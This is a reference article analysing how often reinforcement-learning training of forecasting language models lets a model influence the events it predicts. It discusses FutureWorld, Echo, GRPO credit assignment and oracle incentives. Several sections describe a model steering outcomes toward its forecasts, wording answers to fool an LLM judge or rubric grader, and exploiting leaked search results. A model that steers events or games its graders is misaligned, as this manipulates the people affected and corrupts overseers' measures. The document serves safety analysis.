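# How often training gives a forecasting model a chance to influence what it predicts

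## What counts as a chance to influence a forecast outcome

Forecasting models are machine-learning systems that assign probabilities to future events, such as an election result, tomorrow's high temperature in a city or the words a politician will use in a speech. Many recent ones are large language models. Developers train them by scoring their stated probabilities against what happened, usually with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual estimate.

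That guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, but some forecasts do. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of inflation: a prediction of inflation changes how consumers behave, and their behavior changes inflation. Researchers call this performative prediction. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, in this setting, the honest report generally no longer gets the best score. A model that learns from its scores can therefore, in principle, improve them either by predicting the event better or by pushing the event toward its prediction. How often training makes the second possible depends on the datasets, the timing and who reads the output.

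### One question, from wording to weight update

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Each prompt contained a question and news headlines from before a chosen date. The model wrote out some reasoning and ended with a probability. One question it was given during training was "Will Trump say 'Ukraine' 20+ times during Macron presser today?", and it gave a probability of 0.000.

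A third-party page, Struct's *will trump say tariff 5 times during macron presser today*, preserves the rules of a similar question about the word "tariff" at the same press conference. Plurals and possessives count, other forms of the word do not, and video of the event determines the answer. If the "Ukraine" question had the same rules, it resolved No. In the American Presidency Project's transcript of the event, *The President's News Conference With President Emmanuel Macron of France* (2025), Trump says "Ukraine" eight times by this reference's count, plus one "Ukrainians" that the rules would exclude.

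The reward in training is the negative of the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Here the reward is −(0.000 − 0)² = 0, the highest possible. Twenty mentions would have made it −1, the lowest. Turtel and colleagues cite this answer as a failure because a competent forecaster would not assign zero probability to something merely unlikely. It still received the highest reward, which shows how little a model can learn from one outcome.

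Turtel and colleagues do not say whether this was a training or a test question. In training, the update would have gone roughly as follows. Their first algorithm was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several answers to the same question, four in their case. Each sampled answer, with any searches and reasoning that lead up to it, is a rollout; the question, its rollouts and the rewards that follow make up an episode. Take four invented forecasts of 0.00, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25. With an outcome of 0 the rewards are 0, −0.0025, −0.01 and −0.0625, and their average, −0.01875, is the baseline. Subtracting the baseline from each reward gives the rollout's advantage:

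+0.01875, +0.01625, +0.00875, −0.04375

The update changes the model's weights so that the text of the first three rollouts becomes more likely and the text of the fourth less likely.

Standard GRPO also divides these numbers by their standard deviation (about 0.026 here), which turns them into +0.73, +0.64, +0.34 and −1.71. The absolute size of a gap then hardly matters, so a rollout that leads its group by a thousandth can get as large an advantage as one that leads by a tenth. Turtel and colleagues blamed the division for overconfidence. With it, 39.3% of forecasts landed in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, compared with 7.9% without it. The division can also magnify a very small benefit from steering.

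### How different learners use the score

A supervised learner treats the outcome as a fixed label. If it forecasts 0.3 and the label is 0, the squared error is 0.09 and the slope of that error is 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6, so the update lowers the forecast. This calculation leaves out any effect the forecast had on the label. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, contrasts supervised learning with reinforcement learning, which rewards the whole sampled trajectory, so it can change the intermediate actions as well as the final number.

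GRPO is a policy-gradient method, so it makes sampled responses more or less likely in proportion to their advantage. If a search query or sentence in a rollout happens to influence the outcome and the rollout scores well, the update makes the whole rollout more likely, including that query or sentence, without needing to identify what influenced the outcome.

A value-based learner instead estimates the reward for each available action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose it has two actions, an ordinary forecast and a forecast with some steering text attached, and estimates both at −0.20. It tries the steering action once and receives −0.04. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way, to −0.184. This small change is enough to rank steering first, so the learner picks it most of the time until worse results lower its estimate again. A policy-gradient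 learner would have shifted the probability of steering only slightly after the same lucky sample.

### Four conditions for steering to grow

Steering is output that shifts the outcome toward the forecast, whether or not the model intends it. Training can reinforce steering only when four conditions hold in the same episode: the outcome is still undecided at the time of the rollout, the rollout reaches someone or something able to change that outcome, the model produces steering output, and the learning algorithm attributes the resulting difference in reward to that output.

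In many training episodes, the model has no chance to influence the outcome because the event has already happened. Turtel and colleagues, for example, trained on questions whose outcomes were already in the dataset. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment in which the events are still to come. At 20:00 each day the model searches the web and forecasts questions due to resolve the next day. The system stores the rollout with its prediction time and scheduled resolution time, looks up the outcome at 20:30 the following day, fills in the reward and only then updates the weights. For most of that day, the outcome can still change. An episode counts only if the event itself is still undecided at the time of the rollout. A football match that ended before the rollout doesn't qualify, even if the trainer has to wait hours for the official result.

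A rollout can influence an open outcome only if something connects the two. One of FutureWorld's sample questions asks whether the high in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F on a given day, and a forecast can't change the temperature. But if the question is about what someone will say at a press conference, the speaker can settle it by talking. In a similar case in October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out a list of words. According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), the words were part of an $84,000 betting market on what speakers would say during the call. He had been following those bets beforehand, according to Legal Sports Report's *Predictions Integrity Questioned As Coinbase CEO Reads Markets*. The forecasts were bettors' prices, not a model's output,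 so the episode isn't evidence about training, but it shows a complete causal path from a published forecast, through one reader, to the outcome. Such a path is a lever if it starts in a rollout and ends at the outcome that decides the rollout's score. An episode with an open lever is influenceable.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) has a formal name for the absence of a lever. A target is forecast-invariant if

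P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

where Y is the outcome, A is whatever the forecast conditions on, and do(F) means that someone sets the forecast by hand. In words, one could impose any forecast at all and the odds would stay put. Where they do move, one needs a measure of how far. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) writes the probability of a Yes outcome as p\*(x, ŷ), a function of both the case x and the prediction ŷ that someone gives about it. The effect size δ is a difference between two such values for the same case, one with the steering output and one without it.

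Measured values of δ for a single forecast are rare. The closest is from an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), where people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two while an AI predicted their choice. The AI's prediction policy never changed, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% as participants drifted toward what it predicted. The drift came mainly from the group for whom it always predicted two boxes. The increase of 8.5 percentage points is large, but it built up over repeated rounds, and each prediction went directly to the one person who controlled the outcome. A forecast in a training log is far less likely to reach someone who controls its outcome.

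The model must also sample the behavior that could influence the outcome. Policy-gradient training adjusts the likelihood of text the model has generated, so behavior that appears in no rollout does not affect the weights. On the press-conference question, the behavior might be publishing a forecast with an argument aimed at the speaker's staff. An agent that can only search has less opportunity for influence, because its queries go to outside servers but its forecast may not reach anyone.

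Credit is the easiest condition to get wrong, because all rollouts on a live question are scored against the same outcome. Suppose four rollouts forecast 0.9, one of them also steers, and the event happens because of it. Every rollout scores −0.01, every GRPO advantage is zero, and the steering gains nothing. Now suppose the other three forecast 0.6 instead. They score −0.16 each, the average is −0.1225, and the steering rollout has an advantage of +0.1125. That advantage comes from its higher forecast, and a rollout that forecast 0.9 without steering would have gained exactly as much given the same outcome. A difference emerges only over many questions, because bold forecasts come true more often with steering than without it. A baseline learned across questions could instead credit all four rollouts in the first example, including the three that didn't steer.

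*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing this link through "consequence-invariant" training, in which the objective and the updates depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior, and the downstream effects of a prediction never serve as reward. FutureWorld's daily loop would not qualify, because its updates depend on what happens after the model has answered. The design is still theoretical. The paper supports it with theorems, but for the stage that prepares the training data it lists requirements without giving a finished algorithm.

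### Counting the chances

Four quantities give a first estimate of how much steering occurs during a training run. The right-hand column lists values we assumed to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Rollouts in the whole run | 100,000 |
| ρ | Share of episodes that are influenceable | 1% |
| π | Share of rollouts in influenceable episodes that steer (π0 at the start of training) | 0.1% |
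| δ | Change in the outcome's probability from one steering rollout | 5 percentage points |

The run then contains on average N·ρ·π steering attempts in influenceable episodes, and they change about N·ρ·π·δ outcomes. In the example, 1,000 of the 100,000 rollouts fall in influenceable episodes, and on average one of those steers. The expected number of changed outcomes is 0.05, or about one in every twenty such runs. If rollouts steer independently of each other, about 37% of runs contain no steering attempt in an influenceable episode.

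The formula multiplies its factors, so a tenfold error in any of them becomes a tenfold error in the answer, and π is very uncertain. The formula also assumes that influenceable episodes have as many rollouts as other episodes and that π stays at its initial value. If training does reinforce steering, π rises and so increases the count, which means the formula describes only the start of the process.

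Training can also reward a steering sample when steering didn't change the outcome. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, steering raises that to 65%, and the steering rollout includes a confident Yes forecast that beats the baseline whenever the event occurs. The rollout scores above the baseline 65 times in 100, and training rewards the steering sample each time, even though the event would have happened anyway in 60 of those cases.

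### Incentive, sampling and behavior

Arguments about forecasting models often conflate three separate questions: whether an incentive to steer outcomes exists, whether training ever samples steering, and whether the learner ends up steering. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms that help separate them. An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training experience, would pick up the behavior at a rate above chance; otherwise it is hidden. It is pursued if the learner actually engages in the behavior.

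A simple calculation can show whether a model has an incentive to influence the outcome it forecasts. An honest forecast of 0.60 for an event with a 60% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.24. If the model raises the chance to 65% and forecasts 0.65, its expected score improves to 0.2275, a gain of 0.0125 per episode. In any one episode, though, the second forecast scores either 0.1225 or 0.4225 depending on the outcome, and a difference of 0.30 due to luck easily obscures such a small gain.

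Whether that incentive is revealed depends on the learning algorithm. Krueger and colleagues describe a recommender system whose score rises if users who are hard to predict leave. A learner that sees only the immediate result of each recommendation gets no signal about who leaves later, so the incentive stays hidden. An outer loop that compares whole learners over a longer period and copies the better ones can reveal the incentive, even if the performance measure stays the same. Their experiments confirmed this.

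Sampling is a property of a particular finite run, estimated by N·ρ·π, and is not one of their three terms. An algorithm that can learn to steer may never do so because the run contained one attempt or none, so the absence of steering during training does not prove that the incentive was hidden. Krueger and colleagues similarly warn that limited capacity, too little training or chance can keep a learner from pursuing an incentive that is revealed to it.

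Steering can also occur without any reinforced samples. Hudson lists ways it could arise without a gradient through the model's influence on outcomes. A model might search over candidate forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. Selection between models, for instance through economic competition, might favor those that steer. Developers might build powerful models without gradient updates. And a model trained only on historical questions, for which the count above is zero, might generalize to steering once it is deployed where it has information that it can affect the answer.

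## Training on questions that have already resolved

Developers usually train forecasting models on past events. They collect questions with known answers, show the model only information from before each event and score its forecast immediately. The event is already over, so ρ is zero, and so is N·ρ·π, the expected number of steering attempts that could change the event. In some set-ups, a rollout can still affect how a grader compares the forecast with the label, which is the recorded answer to the question.

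### Two runs on past events

Turtel and colleagues started with 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket. For a second set of experiments, they added 100,000 question-answer pairs that a language-model pipeline had generated from material such as news articles. Only one in eleven of the combined 110,000 questions came from Polymarket, although Han and colleagues describe the dataset as 110,000 resolved Polymarket events.

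For each Polymarket question, Turtel and colleagues picked a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, then retrieved headlines from before that date. The model went through the questions once, in chronological order. They avoided a second pass because the model would already have learned the answers. The outcomes were in the dataset before training began, so the model was replaying past events, although they call the training strictly online and say that each outcome appears right after the event date. The large GRPO run took about three days on eight GPUs.

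GRPO sampled four rollouts per question, or 40,000 for the small dataset and 440,000 for the large one. On 1,265 held-out questions, the model had a Brier score of 0.215 before training (lower is better). GRPO without the division by the standard deviation lowered it to 0.192. ReMax, a policy-gradient method with a learned baseline, reached 0.190 with seven forecasts combined per question. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so the best trained version closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market.

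Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, describes a similar run in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, which Thinking Machines published in March 2026. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" A language-model pipeline wrote the questions, which covered August 2024 to December 2025. Mantic knew the answers, but the model's training data ended before that period. Before training, research agents gathered background on every question, and Mantic stored the results as fixed prompts. The model then produced eight rollouts per question, in batches of 64 questions, with the Brier score as the reward.

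Mantic scored the model on a different scale, where forecasting 50% on every question gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. Training raised the score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. This is equivalent to raising the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to what happened from about 65% to 69%. Without the stored research and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7.

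### Why the event is out of reach

Suppose a prompt is dated 1 March, the event happens on 10 March, and the trainer samples the rollout in May. The model reads headlines from February and writes as if the event were still ahead, but nothing it writes in May can have caused an event in March. The prompt's date limits the information available to the model, but whether the model can affect the event depends only on when the trainer samples the rollout.

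A past event is forecast-invariant because its outcome was fixed before the model made its forecast. All rollouts on a question are scored against the same outcome y, so the reward, −(p − y)², varies only with the forecast p. Two rollouts that both forecast 0.30 get the same reward, even if one adds a passage that might have swayed the people involved.

The passage could still become more likely by coincidence. GRPO reinforces whole rollouts, so if the passage happens to appear in the best forecast of its group, GRPO reinforces it along with the rest of the text. On the next question it may appear in the worst forecast, making it less likely. These effects cancel out on average unless the passage tends to appear in better forecasts, in which case the model is still rewarded for forecasting well and not for influencing the outcome.

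For the larger run by Turtel and colleagues, the expected count is 440,000 × 0 × π = 0. Nobody knows π precisely, but the count is zero for any value of π as long as every event was over before sampling started. A developer can check this by comparing two timestamps.

### Why developers prefer past events

The main reason to train on resolved questions is speed. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, rejected waiting for events to resolve because feedback would come too slowly. They trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, on questions with short written answers, such as the name of a new office-holder. A language model's knowledge stops where its training data stop, so it can be trained to predict later events that have already been reported. This let them turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 training questions.

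Mantic's 10,000 questions fill about 156 batches of 64. If each batch took a week to resolve and the trainer delayed the next update until then, one pass through the questions would take three years. With live questions that resolve overnight, it would still take about five months. These durations are this reference's estimates. A developer could shorten the wait by sampling many batches at once, but most of the updates would then use forecasts from an outdated version of the model.

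### Search that finds answers but can't change them

In both of these runs the developers gathered the background material in advance, so the model never chose what to read. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) had the model search during each rollout, and they used only resolved Polymarket questions. Their agent has up to ten turns. It can run three web searches, open pages, look up old versions of Wikipedia articles and pull financial data, all from before a cutoff date, and then it submits a probability. They trained it on 2,113 questions. Each of the 33 updates used 64 questions with eight rollouts per question, for a total of 16,896 rollouts across all updates.

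In live training, a model's search queries might give it a small chance to influence the outcome, but on a resolved question it sends them too late. One question asked whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, which Afifi and colleagues ran in the same environment for comparison, searched for "Trump Iran direct meeting summit June 2026". The deadline had already passed and the question had resolved No, so even a diplomat who read the query could not have changed the outcome.

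However, the agent might find out what happened. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that search engines' date filters are unreliable. They ran searches for about 390 resolved questions, with the cutoff set to the day each question opened. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page gave away the answer. One cause is that pages change after publication. A search for a 2021 question about North Korean missile launches returned a launch tracker that was first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. On 93 questions from 2025, a model's Brier score was 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read pages with strong or complete leaks.

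Afifi and colleagues therefore put three filters between the agent and the web. The first blocks prediction-market sites and their mirrors. The second removes pages with dates after the cutoff and deletes lines that contain later facts. The third uses Claude Haiku, a small language model, to screen each remaining result. In the Iran example, the filter rejected a Wikipedia article because it mentioned June 18, a week after the cutoff.

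Filters of this kind still let some leaks through. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasting models on past events, includes an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. Of these, 137 (1.37%) contained a fact from after the cutoff. If an agent reads ten such results per question and the leaks are independent, about 13% of its rollouts contain at least one leak.

A model that often finds leaked answers during training gets better at looking up results, which is a different habit from steering them. Afifi and colleagues use 1 − (p − y)² as the reward, so if the event happened, an honest forecast of 0.60 gets 0.84. If the model finds the result during a rollout and submits 0.99, it gets 0.9999, and GRPO reinforces the query that led to the page. Chandak and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained a model on questions whose text still contained hints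 about the answer. The model got worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned shortcuts.

It is hard to tell from its behavior whether the agent in *Do Your Own Research* learned to look for leaks. Its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout, which suggests it wasn't hunting for leaked answers, although a model that found them faster would also search less. Its final score of 0.254 doesn't suggest that it found many. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same (0.256), and answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better (0.25). The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues had left out those that market prices implied were nearly settled, but market prices still did better on the rest, at 0.189.

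### Cases where the label might move

A language model often writes the answers used as labels. For OpenForecaster, DeepSeek-v3 read each news article and wrote questions with answers copied from the text, and a second model checked them. The forecasting model first saw each question after the event had happened and the label had been written, so it could change neither. The same is true of the generated questions in the other two runs. If a pipeline wrote the answer after reading the forecasting model's rollout, the model could influence the label but not the event.

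Grading, however, has to come after the rollout. OpenForecaster answers in free text with a probability attached, and during training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, judges whether the answer means the same as the label. The event and the stored label are already fixed by then, but the verdict isn't, and it determines the reward. The reward is an accuracy term, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, plus an adapted Brier score. For an answer with probability q, that score is 1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is correct and −q² if it isn't. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence therefore earns −0.81 if the judge rejects it and 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 if the judge mistakenly accepts it.

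A vague answer that the judge mistook for the right one could thus gain 2.80, as much as the correct name would at the same confidence. Chandak and colleagues found in a manual check that the judge was right in at least 95% of cases, but training could raise the error rate by favoring wordings that confuse the judge. This would be reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how the developer measures success. The model can therefore influence the label, but learning to fool a grader would not help it change who becomes prime minister.

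Yes/no questions mostly avoid the problem, because a program can compare a numerical forecast with an outcome of 0 or 1. Turtel and colleagues still added an automated scorer that reads the response. It deducts reward for gibberish, out-of-place foreign text or a missing explanation, and can add a bonus for a good explanation. A well-written explanation can therefore raise the reward for a bad forecast without changing the event or the label.

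Some labels are wrong. News articles sometimes report an event late, so a question's resolution date can be wrong too. Chandak and colleagues corrected such dates for their test questions but left the training data alone because of the cost. A rollout can't change the event or the label in these cases, but the errors change what the model learns. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and 5% of labels are flipped at random. The label is then Yes with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, so the best-scoring forecast is 0.59. The model can influence a label only if the developer rechecks labels that contradict its confident forecasts, and if the rechecks are accurate, they change only labels that were wrong.

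A training label can be a market price instead of an outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) used the Polymarket prices of 512 heavily traded questions as training targets. The reward doesn't depend on the event, which might still be months away. If the developer stores the price before sampling, the rollout can't change the event or the label. If the developer reads the price afterwards, a published forecast or a trade could move it, which is usually much easier than influencing an election.

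An earlier model's forecasts may have influenced the events that a later model is trained on. Suppose model A published a forecast of 0.65 before an event, and its readers' reactions raised the chance from 60% to 65%. A year later, a developer trains model B on the same question. Model A may have changed the event, and the label with it, but B's rollouts can change neither, so ρ is still zero for B's training. However, B learns the effects of A's influence as ordinary facts about the world. If B can see or infer A's forecast, it scores better by agreeing with it, and this is accurate forecasting because the chance really was 65%.

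The number of chances for influence is no longer zero if the developer trains on A's old rollouts. A wrote them before the event, so their text may have affected it, and a later update could reinforce whatever in the text had that effect. By the time of the update, the question has resolved and looks like any other question in a historical dataset. To rule out influence, the developer needs to know when each rollout was written and when each event took place.

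### What training on the past leaves open

When every training question has already resolved, the model's forecasts can't influence the outcomes, so training never rewards the model for steering them. The model might still steer outcomes once people read and act on its forecasts. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, trained on historical data. No prediction in the data affected its own outcome, so the data fit both a consequence-blind oracle, which ignores the effects of its predictions, and a consequence-aware one, which takes them into account. The two can give identical answers to past questions and get identical scores.

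An oracle that maximizes its expected score can behave differently after deployment from one that simply reports its estimates. Rubi and Johannes imagine a question on which two forecasts would each come true. If the oracle announces an 80% chance of A, the chance becomes 80%, and if it announces 30%, the chance becomes 30%. Under the Brier score, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the first forecast and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the second, so the score-maximizing oracle would announce 80%. The oracle that simply reports its estimates would be accurate with either forecast, so it would need some other way to choose.

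In another of their examples, one oracle might try to give the most accurate forecast at the moment it answers, while another might try to have been right once the result is in. If the second later gets a chance to affect the event, it has a reason to make its forecast come true. Historical training never provides that chance, so both perform equally well.

Of the four routes to steering that Hudson lists, generalization from historical data fits this situation most directly. Internal search could contribute to it, since a model that compares candidate forecasts by their expected score would choose the honest answer on past questions and 80% in the example above. Selection between models, whether through population-based training or market competition, requires results from events that the models can affect. Training on past events doesn't produce such results, but a developer who repeatedly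 keeps the deployed model with the best live record would be selecting on them. The remaining route, building powerful models without gradient updates, doesn't apply because the runs described here all use gradients.

The reply to the objection is that reward does not encourage steering in these runs, so any steering would have to come from generalization, and a critic needs to explain why a model would generalize that way. Rubi and Johannes give a reason to expect honesty. An honest oracle and a score-maximizing one both have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximizing one also has to work out which report would score best. Under a proper scoring rule, this extra step never improves the score in training, so the simpler, honest policy has an advantage. They don't consider this decisive. They think an oracle that ignores every kind of consequence is unlikely to arise by default,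 and they know of no training method that would make it more likely.

Replayed questions may also provide some evidence against steering, because the prompts look live. Suppose a model is asked about an event with a 60% chance, assumes its forecast will raise that to 65%, and answers 0.65. The event is already over, so the forecast has no effect on it. The model's expected Brier score is 0.2425, instead of the 0.24 it would get for an honest 0.60. That 0.0025 penalty is much smaller than the random variation in the score on a single question. By this reference's calculation, it takes about 1,500 such questions for the average penalty to reach two standard errors. A dataset of 110,000 questions could contain that many.

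But training on resolved questions puts pressure only on the number the model forecasts. The model can add a persuasive passage to an honest forecast without lowering its score. This training also can't correct a model that recognizes past events, forecasts them honestly, and tries to influence outcomes only when people will read its forecasts.

It is also unclear whether training without influence removes a model's existing tendency to steer outcomes. Hudson tested this in a toy environment with models that had learned to manipulate outcomes. Removing the incentive to manipulate reduced the behavior more slowly and less completely than having the models compete in a zero-sum game, where each model's score was its own accuracy minus that of its rivals. Training on resolved questions removes the incentive in much the same way, but a toy environment can't show how much of the tendency would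 remain in a large language model.

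## Training on live questions: the FutureWorld experiment

FutureWorld, a training environment built by Han and colleagues, uses questions about events due the next day. What the model does before an event could therefore affect the outcome it is scored on. Whether it realistically could have done so depends mostly on what the questions are about and who can see the rollouts before the events take place.

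### From evening forecasts to an update

Every day, FutureWorld collects candidate questions from public websites and selects 500 yes/no questions. A program sorts the candidates into domains by keyword and divides the day's quota among the domains as evenly as the supply allows. Within each domain, it groups similar questions and keeps one from each group, so a busy football weekend can't fill the whole dataset.

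In the evening, the model answers each question four times. In each of these rollouts, it can search Google through a simple tool before giving a probability. The sampling settings allow for variety, so the four rollouts may search for different things and arrive at different forecasts. The next evening, once the outcomes are known, each rollout gets the negative of its Brier score as its reward. A rollout without a valid probability gets −1, the same reward as a forecast that was certain and wrong.

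GRPO uses these rewards to update the model. The update treats the model's search queries as actions, so training can make a query more or less likely. The update leaves out the text that the search tool returns.

Many rollouts never get a reward. Over five consecutive days, FutureWorld couldn't find outcomes for an average of 35.65% of its questions at the scheduled time, either because a website was late in reporting the result or because the event itself was postponed or canceled. Han and colleagues discarded these questions. They trained each model for eight days, so if the same share went missing throughout, the totals per model were:

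500 × (1 − 0.3565) × 8 ≈ 2,570 scored questions

2,570 × 4 ≈ 10,300 scored rollouts

These totals are estimates made for this report. Each model also produced about 5,700 rollouts on questions that the system later dropped. The queries in those rollouts also went to the search engine, but training couldn't reinforce them.

Han and colleagues trained three small open-weight models, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. They saved a copy of each model after every day of training, then tested all the copies and the originals on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days. The models also became better calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time.

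Han and colleagues attribute the gains to better information gathering and reasoning. Higher accuracy alone can't rule out steering, because a model that steered outcomes toward its forecasts would also be more accurate. A stronger argument against steering is that the models could have influenced very few of the outcomes in this experiment.

### Echo rewards reasoning instead of outcomes

Echo, a forecasting system from UniPat AI, also trains on events that haven't happened yet, but it doesn't need their outcomes to calculate a reward. In a press release, UniPat AI (2026) says that it evaluates the quality of the model's reasoning instead. It objects that rewards based on outcomes favor lucky guesses and punish good analysis when something very unlikely happens.

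Machine Heart's article *Echo* explains how UniPat AI decides what counts as good reasoning. Language models propose rubrics, or scoring guides, that give 1 to 5 points for things like naming concrete causes and working out how they combine. UniPat AI ranks several models by their rubric scores and compares this with a ranking by how well their forecasts matched real outcomes. It then revises the rubrics for each domain separately to bring the two rankings closer together. According to UniPat AI, the best set for politics has 20 criteria, including whether the model treats a lack of news as evidence and whether it distinguishes what officials post on social media from what they do.

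If an Echo rollout persuaded someone to make the event happen, its reward would stay the same, because the rubric scores only the reasoning. Outcomes can still affect training through the choice of rubric. If models that influence events did better in the outcome-based ranking, UniPat AI might adopt a rubric that favors the way those models reason. This resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, where a slower process selected learners by their results. A single rollout would have a tiny effect, though, because the ranking covers 12 models and more than 1,000 active questions. Machine Heart also notes that the ranking compares models only when they forecast the same question at the same time.

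*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) says that rubrics give quick and interpretable feedback, but that it remains unclear how to design criteria for forecasting and assign credit across a long research process. A model might also learn to write reasoning that scores well without improving its forecasts, which would be the same kind of reward hacking as fooling a grader on a resolved question.

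Outside training, Echo has more opportunity to influence events than FutureWorld does. UniPat AI says that its questions, probabilities and results are public, and that it ran five agents in live markets, four of which had positive results. The company is promoting a product, and it doesn't say that any of these agents changed an outcome. The events in the forecasts it highlights would be hard to influence. One forecast gave NVIDIA a 98% chance of remaining the world's most valuable company until the end of March 2026, when its lead was about $700 billion. UniPat AI presents the trading as a test of the model, so profits from influencing a market wouldn't directly reinforce that behavior.

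### Which outcomes one informed person could change

Estimating ρ for a system that does reward outcomes starts with the questions. The table sorts five of FutureWorld's example questions by whether one person who knew about the question could change the result. The judgments are this reference's own.

| Question | Who could change the outcome? |
|---|---|
| Will the high in Dallas be between 84 and 85°F? | Nobody, short of tampering with the thermometer |
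| Who will win the football match between Shimizu S-Pulse and V-Varen Nagasaki? | A player or referee could shift the odds, at great risk to their career |
| What will the price per kilogram of a certain type of hog be in China? | No single farmer, but perhaps whoever compiles the figure |
| Will Trump visit North Korea by April 30? | Trump could rule it out alone, but a visit needs North Korea's agreement |
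| Which of 22 listed words or topics will Google mention on its next earnings call? | Anyone speaking on the call, in seconds and at almost no cost |

Most of these come from FutureWorld's benchmark, which includes multiple-choice and numerical questions. The training questions are all yes/no, but the format makes little difference to who controls the outcome. The answer to "Will Google say 'banana' on its next earnings call?" is as easy to influence as the answer to a multiple-choice version with "Banana" as an option.

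This took little effort in the Coinbase case. According to Coinbase's *Q3 25 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Brian Armstrong added the words Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3 in one sentence just before the call ended. For any of these words that nobody had said earlier, he raised the chance of a Yes to 100%.

Armstrong responded to the list of words people were betting on, apparently not to any particular forecast. Bloomberg Law reports that the bets were on Kalshi and Polymarket, which call such questions mention markets. The markets had already published the questions, so a model's rollouts on them in a sealed training run would have added nothing to what Armstrong knew. The existence of a public question can change its outcome, but the effect is the same whatever the rollouts contain.

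Live benchmarks also have this problem. The University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* describes Prophet Arena, which tests models on unresolved events, many of them chosen with the help of Kalshi's market data. Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, called it the only benchmark that "can't be hacked". The design does prevent models from memorizing the answers, since they don't exist yet. But if a question is about what someone will say, a person who knows about the question can still change the answer.

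The share of such questions in a dataset depends on its sources. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, says that entertainment questions make up most of the content on prediction markets and that its own question writers largely avoid them. The answers to entertainment questions often depend on a few people, such as the judges of an award. According to Epoch AI, a research organization, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases such as FRED, which holds economic statistics. One person can rarely change an economic statistic. FutureWorld balances its questions across domains, which should limit the share of any one category, however common it is on the source websites.

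This reference assumes that one informed person could change the outcome of 2% to 20% of a broad set of live questions with little money or effort. The evidence above doesn't give an exact percentage. The low end fits a dataset with mostly weather, price and sports questions, and the high end fits one with many mention markets and entertainment questions. One person could clearly change the outcome of one of the five examples above this way, but Han and colleagues picked the examples to illustrate question formats, so they aren't a random sample.

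### How much access changes the estimate

A controllable outcome isn't enough for an influenceable episode, because the rollout also has to reach the person who controls it. If c is the share of questions that someone could easily change and r is the share of those on which a rollout has a working path to such a person, then

ρ = c × r

The table applies this to three designs. One FutureWorld model had an estimated 10,300 scored rollouts, and the last column shows how many out of that number would fall in influenceable episodes under each design. All the ranges are this reference's assumptions.

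| Design | c | r | ρ | Rollouts in influenceable episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts sealed until resolution, search allowed | 2–20% | 0–0.05% | 0–0.01% | 0–1 |
| Forecasts published before resolution | 2–20% | 1–20% | 0.02–4% | 2–410 |
| Agent can post or transact | 5–30% | 10–100% | 0.5–30% | 50–3,100 |

FutureWorld fits the sealed design best. No step of the training loop that Han and colleagues describe publishes a forecast before the outcome is known. Until then, the only parts of a rollout that leave the system are the search queries, which go through a commercial service that returns Google results. The question with the most direct route to someone who could affect the outcome may therefore be the one about whether Google's own earnings call would mention bananas. For the query to have an effect, somebody preparing the call would have to notice it among billions of others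 and decide to mention bananas because of it.

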